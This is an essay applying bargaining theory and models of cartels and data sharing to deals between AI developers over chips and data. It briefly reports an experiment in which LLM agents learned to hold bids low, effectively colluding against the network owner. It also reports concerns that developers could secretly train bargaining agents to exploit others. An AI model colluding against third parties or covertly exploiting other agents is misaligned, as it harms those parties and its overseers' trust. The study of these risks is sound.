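Rivals can also trade across issues. Suppose two developers share a cluster and disagree about who gets it in December and in March. One has a launch in December, so that month is worth 9 to it and March is worth 5. For the other, the values are reversed. If they split each month in half, each gets 4.5 + 2.5 = 7. If each takes the month it values more, each gets 9, without any payment between them. Each month has a fixed number of chip-hours to divide, so the firms can both gain only by settling the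 two months together.

Fearon cites the political scientist Robert Keohane's argument that international institutions help states cooperate by bringing many issues into the same negotiation. Google is Anthropic's supplier, shareholder and reseller, so it has more to trade with Anthropic than a firm that only rents chips to it.

### When the fight costs both sides

Now suppose the developers suspend their shared project while they argue over its terms. Each firm's earnings fall from 10 to 6, and their combined earnings fall from 20 to 12. Any division of the 20 that gives each firm more than 6 is better for both than continuing the dispute, so one firm's share could be anywhere between 6 and 14.

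The shared loss gives both firms a reason to settle, but it also lets each threaten the other. One firm can demand 13 and say it will suspend the project otherwise. If the other firm believes this, it should accept 7, because 7 is more than 6. But the threatening firm would also lose 4 a quarter by suspending the project, so its rival may doubt that it would follow through. Fearon describes trade disputes of the 1990s in the same terms. One government, typically the United States, threatened to impose tariffs, which would hurt both sides, unless its trading partner opened its markets further.

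Such threats favour the firm that would lose less. Suppose one developer could earn 9 alone and the other only 3. Their combined earnings outside the deal are still 12, so the project still adds 8. If they split that 8 equally, under Kalai and Kalai's rule, the first firm gets 13 and the second gets 7. An even split of the full 20 would leave the stronger firm just 1 better off than on its own. Data centre owners with other tenants waiting are in the stronger firm's position, and so are tenants whose next data centre is about to open.

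Patience is less helpful in these disputes than with one-off losses. An extra 1 a quarter is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total, which is 2 at δ = 0.5 and 10 at δ = 0.9, so a patient firm has more to gain by holding out for better terms. In Fearon's model of two states that each wait for the other to give in, the average delay before they agree grows without limit as they come to value the future as much as the present.

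In a zero-sum dispute the total is fixed, so no settlement can leave both sides better off than fighting would. Any pressure to settle therefore has to come from the rest of their relationship. The dispute on its own also can't produce a breakdown, which is possible only when fighting can reduce the total. Lawyers' fees alone are enough to do that, so hardly any real dispute stays strictly zero-sum once the fighting starts.

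Pure conflict is rare among simple two-player games. Dafoe and colleagues point to a classification of games in which each player has two choices and ranks the outcomes from best to worst. There are 144 different games of this kind, and the players have some common interest in the great majority of them. Pure conflict may be more common in real disputes between companies, because they are likely to argue most about whatever is scarce.

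### How a dispute changes type

Two developers that share a data centre can only divide the chips it has this quarter, so a dispute over those chips is zero-sum. By next year the same two developers could add more. If they can afford a new building only by both signing up for space in it, their dispute over who pays what is non-zero-sum, because neither gets the building unless they agree. But a developer that is turning customers away now can't wait for next year, and it will treat the dispute over chips as zero-sum for as long as the shortage lasts.

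A dispute can also become more zero-sum. While a market is growing fast, two developers can both add customers. Once nearly everyone who wants a chatbot has one, each developer gains customers mostly by taking them from the other, so it loses more than before by helping its rival serve users.

Babic and Wong (2026) make a related case about the United States and China in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*. They argue that a country can keep others from using its AI models, but one user's access doesn't stop anyone else from using them. They compare the situation to a *stag hunt*, in which hunters can either catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, no one has a reason to desert a hunt that the others have joined.

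The argument applies less well to firms than to countries. A developer may lose customers to a rival that copies its model's answers, even if those answers are easy to share.

A dispute also changes type when the parties change what they care about. Suppose a developer cares about its lead as well as its own earnings, so it subtracts a fraction k of its rival's earnings from its own, where k ranges from 0 (it cares only about its own earnings) to 1 (it cares only about the gap). The arrangement gives each firm 10 per quarter instead of 6, which the developer values at 10 − 10k instead of 6 − 6k. Staying in the arrangement is therefore worth 4(1 − k) per quarter. At k = 1 this is zero, because the rival gains as much as the developer does.

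Side payments become harder too. Handing over x costs the firm x and also raises its rival's earnings by x, so it feels like a loss of (1 + k)x. At δ = 0.9 the largest one-off loss that it accepts is

36 × (1 − k) / (1 + k)

which is 36 at k = 0, 12 at k = 0.5 and zero at k = 1. Cheating becomes more attractive as well. If a cheated partner earns 2 in that quarter, the lowest discount factor at which a firm stays honest is (1 + 2k)/(2 + k). That rises from 0.5 at k = 0 to 0.8 at k = 0.5, and at k = 1 it reaches 1, so a firm that discounts the future at all will cheat.

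Political scientists call this the relative-gains problem, and in the 1980s and 1990s they argued over whether it stops states from cooperating. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agrees that it hinders cooperation when there are only two parties, but finds that it matters much less if their situation wasn't a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. Suppose two developers agree on a common file format, and each earns 10 if both keep to it but 6 if either abandons it. A firm that subtracts k times its rival's earnings from its own compares 10(1 − k) with 6(1 − k), so it keeps to the format for any k below 1.

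Snidal also finds that the problem shrinks as the number of competitors grows. For example, suppose a firm cares only about its lead over the average of its rivals, and a deal earns it and one rival 4 each. If that is its only rival, its lead doesn't change. With two rivals, the average rival gains 2, so the firm's lead grows by 2. With four rivals, it grows by 3.

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Joseph Grieco, a defender of the relative-gains argument, replied that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the problem. Snidal answered with a further proof that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, even without those assumptions. He allows that relative gains may still shape who cooperates with whom when a few states matter most. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and if a developer compares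 itself with just one of them, the others do little to help those two cooperate.

The value of k need not be a fixed trait of a company. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argues that states care about relative gains because of the constraints they face, and that their goals needn't differ from those of states that don't. Economists already treat firms this way, as *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* explains. They assume that a firm maximises profit whether it has a monopoly or many competitors, and explain its behaviour by its market. On this view, when a slight lead brings most of the customers, or when a rival that pulls ahead could drive a developer out of business, the developer acts as if only its lead mattered. If customers were spread across several models, the same managers would care less about the lead.

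Under Fearon's stricter test, a relative-gains problem exists only if one side fears that the other will use today's gain to extract more from it later, and the two sides can't divide the benefits in a way that prevents this. Hard bargaining over who gets more isn't evidence of this problem. Fearon finds little evidence of such fears in the trade negotiations that Grieco and others had studied.

By that test, Meta's unexplained refusal to supply Anthropic isn't evidence either. The fear would be reasonable if the rented chips helped Anthropic take customers whom Meta could never win back. Threatening to end the rental would not bring them back.

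### Alliances against a third firm

When three or more parties compete for a fixed total, two of them can still gain by cooperating at the third's expense. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) generated 1,000 random three-player games in which the payoffs always added up to 1. They found that in 54% of the games, fixing one player's behaviour could leave the other two in a social dilemma, where they would do better by cooperating but greed or fear could lead them to cheat.

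The main example is a game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour, and on each turn must either give one to another player or throw one away. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins, and winners share a prize of 1. If everyone throws their chips away, all three tie and get 1/3 each. If two players give their chips to each other, they get 1/2 each and the third gets nothing. But either of them would do better still by accepting the other's chips and giving none back.

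Hughes and colleagues trained AI agents on this game by reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error. Three agents that learned independently ended up throwing their chips away. When the researchers replaced one agent with a program that copied another agent's moves, the copied agent learned to give, because it always got its gifts back. Next they let the agents make contracts that the game enforced. Two agents with contracts shut out a third without them, and when all three could make contracts, they competed to be in the winning pair.

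The agents also learned to form alliances when the only penalty for breaking a contract was a fine, though they gave fewer chips. For this to work, the researchers had to make the agents offer contracts at random during training. Otherwise the agents would have learned early on, while they were still breaking most contracts by accident, that signing a contract led to a fine.

An alliance of this kind is hard to keep together if the allies can pay each other. Suppose two of three firms split a total of 1 equally. The third can offer one of them 0.6 and keep 0.4, which leaves both better off. The firm left out can then make its own offer. No division is safe from this, because some pair of firms always holds at most 2/3 and could take everything by allying. So contracts matter as much to an alliance inside a zero-sum contest as to an arrangement that creates new value.

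The threat of exclusion can also speed up a settlement. Fearon notes that when talks on the Single European Act of 1986 stalled over British objections, France and Germany raised the prospect of forming their own free trade area. A party that others can leave out has less reason to hold out, because the rest may settle without it while it delays. AI developers that are slow to agree on terms for a shared data centre also risk being left out.

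### Ten rounds of bidding for network capacity

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested how AI agents divide a fixed resource. The agents ran on Google's Gemini Pro in separate sessions and couldn't talk to each other. In each of ten rounds, they bid for shares of a network's capacity. Each agent paid its bid and got a share of the capacity equal to its share of the total bids. In the example the paper covers in most detail, capacity was worth 2 to the agent.

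The division of capacity was zero-sum, but the agents' total earnings weren't fixed, because each agent's bid was subtracted from what it earned. If two agents both bid 0.5, each gets half the capacity and earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.50. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but earns 0.90. Bidding 0.5 is the equilibrium for selfish players, because neither can gain by changing its bid alone. When both bid 0.1, either agent could earn 1.21 in that round by raising its bid alone to about 0.35.

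Agents told to think only about the current round settled at the selfish equilibrium. Agents told to maximise earnings over all the rounds changed slowly, in ways that depended on where they started. They cooperated reliably when the prompt pointed out the benefit of lowering bids together, set low bids as the goal, and advised them to punish an opponent who took advantage. Under that prompt, one agent dropped to 0.1 while the other dropped to 0.2. The lower bidder earned 0.566 and stayed at 0.1, expecting the other to match it so that both would earn 0.90. But if capacity was worth as much to the other agent, that agent was already earning about 1.13 and would have earned less in the next round by matching. The pair still reached the best joint outcome over successive runs.

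The paper measures the agents' joint success by adding up their earnings, which leaves out the network's owner, who collects the bids. When both agents bid 0.5, they earn 1.0 in total and the owner collects 1.0. When both bid 0.1, they earn 1.8 and the owner collects 0.2. The total is 2 either way, so if the owner counts as a player, the game is zero-sum and the two bidders have formed an alliance against the owner. Developers that agreed to hold down their offers for chips would be doing the same to data centre owners.

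Cooperation also broke down easily. In a second game, each agent chose how much to buy, and every purchase raised the price for both. Two agents moved from the selfish quantity of 5 each to the jointly best 3.75 by the fifth round. They began to drift back in the ninth, and in the tenth the agent that Yao and colleagues tracked maximised its own earnings. With more than two agents, cooperation failed when each could see only the total, not the others' individual choices. When the resource was worth much more to one agent than to the other, both switched abruptly to selfish play.

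The experiment provides very little evidence about firms. The prompt told the agents how to cooperate, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the prompt and the model. The agents couldn't leave, merge, sign a contract or add capacity, and they had no customers or investors. If the results did apply to firms, they would not be encouraging, because AI developers see only part of what their rivals do and, as the Memphis lease showed, the same chips can be worth far more to one developer than to another.

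## Why do disputes break down when a settlement would serve both sides?

The two developers in the running example lose a combined 8 for every quarter their dispute lasts, so they should do better by settling. Yet rivals sometimes fail to settle. Political scientists have studied the same puzzle in war, where the losses are far larger.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two players who can divide $100 if they agree on a split. Either can choose to fight instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both should prefer any split that gives each more than $30. The range of possible deals is $40 wide, equal to their combined cost of fighting.

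An explanation of a fight between firms has to show why the two sides couldn't agree to the likely result in advance and save the cost of fighting, not just that one of them had something to gain. Fearon examines three explanations for war between states: private information combined with a motive to bluff, promises that one side can't be trusted to keep, and disputed goods that can't be divided. He assumes that leaders are rational, but accepts that irrational leaders and domestic politics cause wars too. A chief executive's grudge could likewise end a deal that serves both companies.

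### Bluffing about the alternative

If both players felt sure of winning, each would value the fight at 100 − 20 = $80, and no split of $100 would satisfy both. Rational people with the same information shouldn't disagree that much, so each side must know something that the other doesn't. They could share what they know, but each gets better terms by exaggerating.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer wants to rent a cluster of chips that would earn it 10 a month before rent. Without this tenant, the owner would make 1 a month from the cluster. Half of such tenants could clear 6 a month at another site, so they will pay at most 4 here. The rest could clear only 2 elsewhere and will pay up to 8. The owner can't tell which kind a tenant is. If it asks for 4, it gets 4 for certain. If it asks for 8, it gets 8 half the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 4.5. So it asks for 8, and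 half the time the tenant leaves, although any rent between 1 and 4 would have made both better off.

Telling the owner about another site doesn't lower a tenant's rent, because if it did, every tenant would claim to have one. The owner therefore learns nothing from the claim and still asks for 8. Fearon proves a general version of this for states. If a state loses nothing by making an announcement, the announcement changes neither the other side's demand nor the risk of war.

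A claim becomes believable when backing it up would be too expensive for a bluffer. A tenant might show that it could leave by signing for a second site before the talks end. Anthropic's decision to place its own chips in other companies' data centres probably gives SpaceX better evidence of whether it might leave than November's anonymous post did, although Anthropic may simply need the capacity. Such signals are risky because a tenant that has paid for a second site has less reason to stay at the first.

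Some information also loses its value once the other side has it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan could not have explained this estimate to the Russians without revealing the plans it depended on. A developer with a strong unreleased model could face a similar choice. Showing the model to a supplier that is also a competitor might win better terms, but it would warn that competitor.

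Fearon himself doubts that secrets about strength explain many wars. He knew of no clear case in which a government concluded from its opponent's firmness in a crisis that its own chances of winning were worse. But governments often did revise their view of how willing the opponent was to fight. The equivalent for companies is how willing the other side is to walk away, as in the cluster example.

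### A promise that the customer won't want to keep

Two companies can know everything about each other and still fail to agree. Suppose a supplier of compute and its customer also compete for users. The numbers in this example are invented, and money next year is worth the same as money now.

This year the disputed chips are worth 4 to the supplier and 10 to the customer. Next year the two will divide a market worth 100. If the supplier keeps the chips, it will get 60 and the customer 40. If it rents them to the customer, who uses them to build a better product, the supplier will get 45 and the customer 55. The rental therefore creates a gain of 6 this year and moves 15 from the supplier to the customer next year.

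The customer can afford 12 in rent. At that price the supplier loses 7, because it receives 12 but gives up 4 now and 15 later. So it asks the customer to promise not to go after some of the supplier's clients next year, worth 10 in all. If the customer keeps the promise, both gain 3. But by next year the customer will already have used the chips, and it will lose 10 if it keeps its word. The supplier expects the customer to break the promise, so it refuses to rent.

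| | Supplier's gain | Customer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| No rental | 0 | 0 |
| Rent of 12, promise kept | 3 | 3 |
| Rent of 12, promise broken | −7 | 13 |
| Rent of 22, no promise | 3 | 3 |

This is a *commitment problem*. Nobody has lied, but the customer would be better off if it could bind itself to its promise. A court would enforce a promise to pay a fixed sum, but a promise not to compete hard for a rival's clients is hard to define and may be illegal. The customer might keep its word anyway because it will need more chips later, but the stronger the rental makes it, the less it will depend on this supplier.

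Fearon explains preventive war in the same way. A declining state may attack a rising one even if it doesn't expect the rising state to attack, because it fears the terms it will have to accept once the other is stronger. Refusing to rent out chips is a much milder response to the same fear. That fear may have been one of Meta's reasons for turning Anthropic down.

If the customer has the money, it can solve the problem by paying more at the start, as the last row of the table shows. It could also pay 12 and give the supplier a claim on 18% of next year's earnings, worth about 10. Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, so they recover part of whatever they lose to a stronger Claude. Fearon describes a similar practice in European diplomacy, called compensation. States that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, which reduced the rivals' motive to attack.

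A supplier can also make concessions gradually by renting out its chips a few at a time. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models two states that repeatedly divide territory, where the land each holds now determines its chances in a later war. If strength rises smoothly with territory, the states never fight, because there is always a concession small enough to be worth making for another period of peace. Even without war, though, a state that starts well ahead can absorb the other step by step when a little extra land greatly improves a state's chances. When extra land makes less difference, the two settle into a stable division.

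War becomes possible in this model if a single transfer causes a sudden jump in strength, as when a state gains land on the far side of a mountain range. Fearon suggests that firms bargaining over market shares under the threat of a price war could face the same problem. Short compute leases resemble gradual transfers because the supplier can stop at the next renewal, but a lease large enough to train a model that wins most of the market would cause a sudden jump.

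### Prizes that don't split

Some things lose most of their value when people divide them. Suppose two developers want the same linked cluster for a training run this quarter. The whole cluster is worth 50 to either developer, but half is worth only 10 because the run would finish too late. If they split it, they get a total of 20 instead of 50.

Fearon accepts that a prize that can't be divided could cause a war but thinks it rarely does. The immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian War was which prince would take the Spanish throne, and in principle the two candidates could have taken turns. Mafia families have drawn lots for construction contracts to avoid fighting over them. The developers could likewise toss a coin for the cluster, giving each an average value of 25, or one could pay the other to wait.

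Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes should count as commitment problems. A coin toss can settle who gets the prize only if the loser accepts the result. Taking turns on a computing cluster works only if the developer that goes first hands it over on time, even if its training run is going well and it wants another month.

### Why patient firms may wait longer to agree

Patience makes promises easier to keep, but rivals must first agree on terms, and Fearon argued in his 1998 article that patient rivals hold out longer. A simple waiting contest illustrates the losses from delay.

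Suppose two firms can earn 20 a quarter together, but only two contracts are available. One gives 12 to the first firm and 8 to the second, and the other does the reverse. Each firm earns 6 a quarter until one accepts the contract that favors the other. Let r be the firms' quarterly discount rate, so that r = 10% corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.9.

Holding out costs a firm 8 − 6 = 2 a quarter. If its rival gives in, the firm gets 12 instead of 8 from then on, and the extra 4 a quarter is worth 4/r today. If h is the rate per quarter at which the rival is likely to give in, holding out breaks even when

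h × 4/r = 2, so h = r/2

The firm would keep waiting if its rival were more likely than that to give in, and would give in immediately if the rival were less likely. The contest can last only if each firm gives in at exactly this rate. Together they give in at the rate r, so the average wait is 1/r quarters, or ten quarters at r = 10% and 50 quarters (twelve and a half years) at r = 2%.

The delay uses up half of the gain from settling. Holding out is never better than giving in, so each firm can expect only the 8 a quarter it would get by giving in at the start, which is 2 more than it earns alone. Together the firms can expect to gain 4 a quarter, whereas an immediate deal would gain them 8. This is true for any r, because patient firms wait longer but lose less from each quarter's delay. If the contracts were closer together, at 11 and 9, the average wait would fall by two-thirds and the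 firms would lose only a quarter of the gain.

Firms don't always get stuck like this. If both expect one of them to give in, it does so immediately and nothing is lost. In Fearon's numerical example, each state loses five times what the disputed terms are worth for each year without a deal, and discounts the future by 10% a year. Even in the slowest equilibrium, they settle within a year about 63% of the time.

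The model also implies that rivals will agree faster when the gains from a deal won't last long. Anthropic and SpaceX took only about six weeks to agree on their first, easily cancelled lease, which fits, but they may also have moved quickly because delay was expensive for both.

One objection is that money divides finely, so one firm could offer 10 each. In standard bargaining models where both sides know everything and can propose any split, they agree immediately, however patient they are. Fearon acknowledges this, but notes that delay can return when the sides have private information. For example, the tenant with another site available could prove it by waiting longer than a bluffer would be willing to. We can't tell from theory how often this will happen. Contests over rent should be shorter than contests over a choice between two technical standards, where compromise is harder.

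### When AI systems do the bargaining

Developers may increasingly leave bargaining to AI agents. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an article for the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, Torges argues that separately built agents could fail to agree even if each did exactly what its developer wanted. Hammond and colleagues also list private information and difficulty making commitments as causes of conflict between AI systems.

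Torges argues that disputes can break down partly because there are several sensible ways to divide a gain. The developers in the earlier example could earn 9 and 3 alone and 20 together. The first developer's agent would claim 13 if it were trained to split the gain of 8 equally, and the second's would claim 10 if it were trained to split the total equally. These claims add up to 23, so if neither agent gives way, the developers earn only 12. Each agent has a reason to be stubborn, because an agent that accepts any offer will get bad ones.

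Bargaining offers vary across societies. Torges cites experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers were usually 42% to 48% of the sum among Western university students, but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies.

Torges sees two ways for developers to prevent such failures. They could make their systems compatible, for example by agreeing on training environments, rewards or instructions for high-stakes negotiations. Or they could build one system together, through a joint project or a full merger. He thinks they should agree before deployment, while they can't yet tell which arrangement would favour them. Once the systems are running, training may have fixed their bargaining rules, and developers would have to bargain again over a common rule, which could favour some of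 them over others.

Developers might still not agree, because each could prefer a different arrangement. Torges compares them to two people who want to go to a concert together but disagree about whether to hear Bach or Stravinsky. If one openly buys a ticket, the other will follow. But in a close race, each developer may commit to a design before it knows the other's choice. If they release improved systems repeatedly, each may refuse to adapt this time in the hope that the other will adapt next time. Torges finds agreement close to guaranteed only when one developer is clearly ahead, and then the leader may dominate anyway.

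Torges argues that skill at bargaining doesn't settle which of several reasonable rules highly capable systems should use, as the example of the 13 and the 10 shows. He accepts that many advanced systems might reason their way to a shared rule, but doesn't think training is certain to produce that habit. He also argues that destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments might make it impossible for agents to fight a little and then return to talks. Disputes over chip rental rarely involve either, and people can usually step in, so his argument is much stronger for the catastrophes he is worried about than for ordinary deals.

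Torges also expects an agreement on compatible systems to be largely self-enforcing, because a developer that abandoned it would harm itself too. That is less certain if developers can cheat, for example by signing up to an equal-split rule and quietly training their agents to demand more from agents that tend to give way.

### What ended past cartels

Cartels, groups of competing firms that agree to raise prices or divide up a market, provide one of the longest records of rivals trying to cooperate. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed a wide range of studies and found that cheating ended cartels only occasionally. Many economists had expected secret price-cutting to destroy cartels, following a 1964 article by George Stigler. Cartels failed most often because new firms entered the market or because of bargaining problems, such as members failing to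 agree on new terms when conditions changed. Those disagreements often caused price wars too.

The cartels in these studies lasted about five years on average. Many collapsed within a year, others lasted five to ten years, and some lasted decades. Connor (2011) reports a median duration of 57 months and a mean of 82, which suggests that a minority of cartels lasted much longer than the rest.

Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. They separated cartels that the authorities broke up from those that died a "natural death" through defection, disagreement or new competitors. A third of the cartels had a compensation scheme for when members' sales differed from their agreed shares, and these were significantly less likely to break up. Those that retaliated against suspected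 cheats were more likely to collapse.

That result need not contradict the repeated game, in which the threat of punishment keeps firms from cheating. Firms never have to carry out a threat that works, so most recorded punishments come from cartels where the threat failed. Retaliation may also be a sign of trouble that had already started. The result on patience fits the theory better, since cartels with a member near bankruptcy were more fragile. Changes in market interest rates had no clear effect.

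Changes in a cartel's membership don't seem to be a sign of collapse. Havell found in a thesis that cartels whose membership changed more often were less likely to break down in any given period.

Levenstein and Suslow warn that these samples are not random. Many of the cartels are in the data because prosecutors caught them, and the ones that escaped may have been different. Cheating may also matter more than it appears to in the record, because firms that expected it may never have formed a cartel. Fearon makes a similar point about states, which rarely negotiate seriously over deals they expect the other side to break. Historians also find it hard to tell whether a price war marked a cartel's end or was a punishment meant to preserve it.

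AI developers that rent each other compute can sue over a broken contract, which cartel members generally couldn't do. Being able to sue makes cheating easier to deter, but only on terms that a judge can check. It does less to help developers agree on new terms when the market changes. AI markets change much faster than the markets for bitumen and rubber chemicals, which some of the convicted cartels sold.

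## Is sharing data harder than sharing compute?

A contract for compute is fairly easy to check, but it is much harder to tell whether a rival handed over all the data it promised and whether the data was any good. A buyer can't fully judge a dataset until it has trained on it, so the seller has to hand over the data first.

When a data deal ends, the developer that gave the data can't take it back the way SpaceX can take back its chips. It can ask the other side to delete its copy, but it can't easily check that it did, and deletion doesn't undo what a model has already learned from the data.

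That weakens the threat behind a repeated deal. Suppose the two developers in the running example are pooling data, and one cheats and leaves with enough of the other's data to earn 8 a quarter on its own instead of 6. The discount factor needed to keep a firm honest rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. If the data lets the cheat earn 9, the discount factor needed is 0.8. The problem is smaller when data goes stale quickly, because a firm that leaves misses the next batch. A deal to share a continuing feed of new user requests is therefore easier to sustain than a deal to share a finished archive.

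### Two firms that could pool their records

Even honest firms may have reason not to share data. *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) analyzes when two rivals would pool their data if neither lied and all the data was of the same kind. Its example is taxi companies that use trip records to schedule drivers. More records improve their predictions, so drivers waste less time and each ride costs less to provide.

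Each firm chooses how much to sell, and the price it can charge falls as either firm sells more. With the highest possible price set at $100, firm 1's price is

100 − q₁ − γq₂

where q₁ and q₂ are the quantities sold and γ measures how similar the products are. At γ = 0 the two products don't compete, and at γ = 1 they are identical. The cost of providing one unit depends on n, the amount of data a firm has:

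c(n) = a + b / n^β

Here a is the cost with a perfect prediction model, and the rest is the cost of prediction errors. The exponent β is at most 1 and is lower for harder tasks, where errors shrink more slowly as data grows. At β = 1/2, for example, a firm needs four times the data to halve the cost of its errors.

Firm 1's profit is (100 − q₁ − γq₂ − c₁)q₁, which is highest when q₁ = (100 − γq₂ − c₁)/2. Solving this together with the matching equation for firm 2 gives

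q₁ = (100(2 − γ) − 2c₁ + γc₂) / (4 − γ²)

and a profit of q₁². So a firm gains when its own cost falls and loses when its rival's does. If the firms pool their data, both have the same lower cost, c_s. Pooling raises firm 1's profit when

2(c₁ − c_s) > γ(c₂ − c_s)

In words, twice the firm's own saving must exceed γ times its rival's. The firms share only if this holds for both. The firm with less data always meets this condition because it saves more, so sharing depends on whether the firm with more data meets it too.

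Suppose one firm has 16 million records and the other has 9 million. Let a be $10, b be $120 with n counted in millions, and β be 1/2. Without sharing, their unit costs are 10 + 120/4 = $40 and 10 + 120/3 = $50. If they pool all 25 million records, both unit costs fall to 10 + 120/5 = $34.

| | Firm with 16 million records | Firm with 9 million records |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per unit, apart | $40 | $50 |
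| Cost per unit, pooled | $34 | $34 |
| Profit with identical products, apart | $544 | $178 |
| Profit with identical products, pooled | $484 | $484 |
| Profit with γ = 0.5, apart | $642 | $348 |
| Profit with γ = 0.5, pooled | $697 | $697 |

If the products are identical, pooling improves both firms' models but leaves the larger firm $60 worse off. It saves $6 a unit, but its rival saves $16 and sells more, which pushes the price down from about $63 to $56 and reduces the larger firm's margin and sales. If the products are only half alike, the larger firm gains from pooling. It neither gains nor loses when γ, the similarity of the products, is 0.75, because twice its own saving (2 × 6) then equals γ times its rival's (0.75 × 16).

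Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that a firm pools its data only with a rival that holds enough of the total. When products are identical and β is 1/2, the rival needs about 40%, so the larger firm in the example would not pool its data with the smaller one, which has 36%. The threshold falls to about 31% when the products are less similar (γ = 0.5). It is higher if the firms compete by setting prices instead of quantities, because price competition is fiercer.

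Harder tasks make sharing more attractive. On an easy task, 16 million records already remove most of the errors, so the larger firm gains little from 9 million more. At β = 1, it would pool its data only if γ were below about 0.63. Training the most capable AI models is presumably a hard task, which may favor sharing, but the developers' chatbots are close substitutes, which may discourage it.

The outlook for data sharing is worse if customers spend a fixed sum on the product whatever its price. In that version of the model, if the firms sell identical products, the one with more data always loses by pooling it.

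### Sharing a part, or charging for it

The larger firm could hand over only some of its records. Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that the firms would choose the amounts that maximise their two gains multiplied together, a standard model of bargaining between equals called the Nash bargaining solution. The smaller firm then shares all its data and the larger one shares only a fraction, about 30% in the example with identical products. There the firms earn about $613 and $271, each more than it would earn without sharing. At γ = 0.5 the larger firm shares about 70%. If it had ten times as much data as its rival and sold an identical product, it would share less than 0.5%.

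Partial sharing gives the two firms $884 in total, while pooling everything would give them $968. So they would do better still if the smaller firm got all the data and paid the larger firm between $60 and $306.

Paying for data is harder to arrange than paying rent on chips, though. The larger firm loses $60 in every period the data is useful, or about $600 in today's money if the data never ages and the discount factor is 0.9. A firm that stops paying for a dataset keeps it, whereas a tenant that stops paying for chips loses them, so the seller needs the money upfront or a court that will collect it.

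Other models give similar results. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz (2023) show in *Selling Data to a Competitor* that selling data on all consumers to a rival can lower the firms' total profit, while selling data on only some of them can help both firms but hurt consumers. In *The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets*, a specialist firm willingly gives data to a larger company that is entering its market. The larger company uses the data in place of its own investment, so it comes to depend on the specialist and competes less aggressively.

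When there are more than two firms, they must also choose whom to share with. Tsoy and Konstantinov simulated markets of three and four firms, in which the firm with the most data proposes a data-sharing group first. The groups got smaller on average as products became more alike and tasks became easier.

Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets*, call an exchange stable if no group of firms could break away and all do better, even if the remaining firms then pooled all their data. If every customer goes to the most accurate firm, a stable exchange always exists. For example, two of three equally matched firms can pool their data, exclude the other firm and take half the market each. Neither wants to admit the excluded firm, because its own share would fall to a third.

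If customers respond gradually to quality, there may be no stable exchange. Even a slightly better model then wins a firm some customers, so many more side deals could tempt it away. The AI market, where customers are spread over several chatbots, looks more like this case. Tang and colleagues show that stability returns if the members of each group split their revenue equally, but for rival developers that would be close to a merger.

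### When the rival can get the data elsewhere

A firm that refuses to share data may not keep its rival from getting equivalent data. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) models a publisher and an AI company that compete for the same readers. The publisher decides what fraction α of its content to share. The AI company then decides what amount x to commission from outside experts. Readers use the publisher only if the AI company lacks what they want, which happens with probability (1 − α)(1 − x).

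In their numerical example, the whole readership is worth 1 to whichever company has it, and commissioning a full replacement for the publisher's content costs 0.32. If the publisher shares nothing, the AI company commissions the full replacement, takes every reader and earns 1 − 0.32 = 0.68, while the publisher earns nothing.

Suppose the publisher shares 68% of its content and keeps 32% of the readers. To win those readers, the AI company would have to spend as much on experts as the readers are worth, so it doesn't try. The publisher also pays the AI company 0.1 per unit of data shared, or 0.068 in total. The publisher ends up with 0.32 − 0.068 = 0.252 and the AI company with 0.68 + 0.068 = 0.748. Both do better because nobody spends 0.32 on experts.

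The model adds the rival's outside option to the sharing decision. In its main version, a deal can leave both sides at least as well off only if the publisher pays or shares for free. If expert content only partly duplicates the publisher's, both sides can also gain from a deal in which the AI company pays.

These results rest on two strong assumptions: the AI company has to accept whatever the publisher offers, and experts can replace all of the publisher's data. The second might be roughly true of coding exercises or reference articles, which AI developers can commission from contractors. It is much less true of records of what millions of people ask a chatbot, so a developer that refuses to share those probably does keep them from its rivals.

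### Would rivals tell the truth about their data?

Suppose several firms send copies of their data to a trusted administrator, which gives each of them some of the others' records. A firm might hide part of its data, since it can still train on what it hides while its rivals can't. Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, designed a contract that removes this incentive. The firm with the most data receives all the data, and each of the others receives just enough to keep the ratio between the firms' accuracies the same as before sharing.

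If accuracy grows with the square root of the data, the firms with 16 million and 9 million records have accuracy scores in the ratio 4 to 3. The larger firm gets all 25 million records, which raises its score from 4 to 5. To keep the ratio the same, the smaller firm's score must rise from 3 to 3.75. That takes about 14 million records, so it receives about 5 million more. Customers then have no reason to switch, and each firm closes 25% more sales.

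Hiding data under this contract hurts the firm that does it. If the larger firm declared only 9 million records, the administrator would treat the two firms as equals and bring the smaller one up to 18 million records instead of 14 million. The larger firm would still end up with 25 million, but it would face a stronger competitor. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that declaring honestly is each firm's best choice whatever the others declare, as long as extra data brings diminishing returns.

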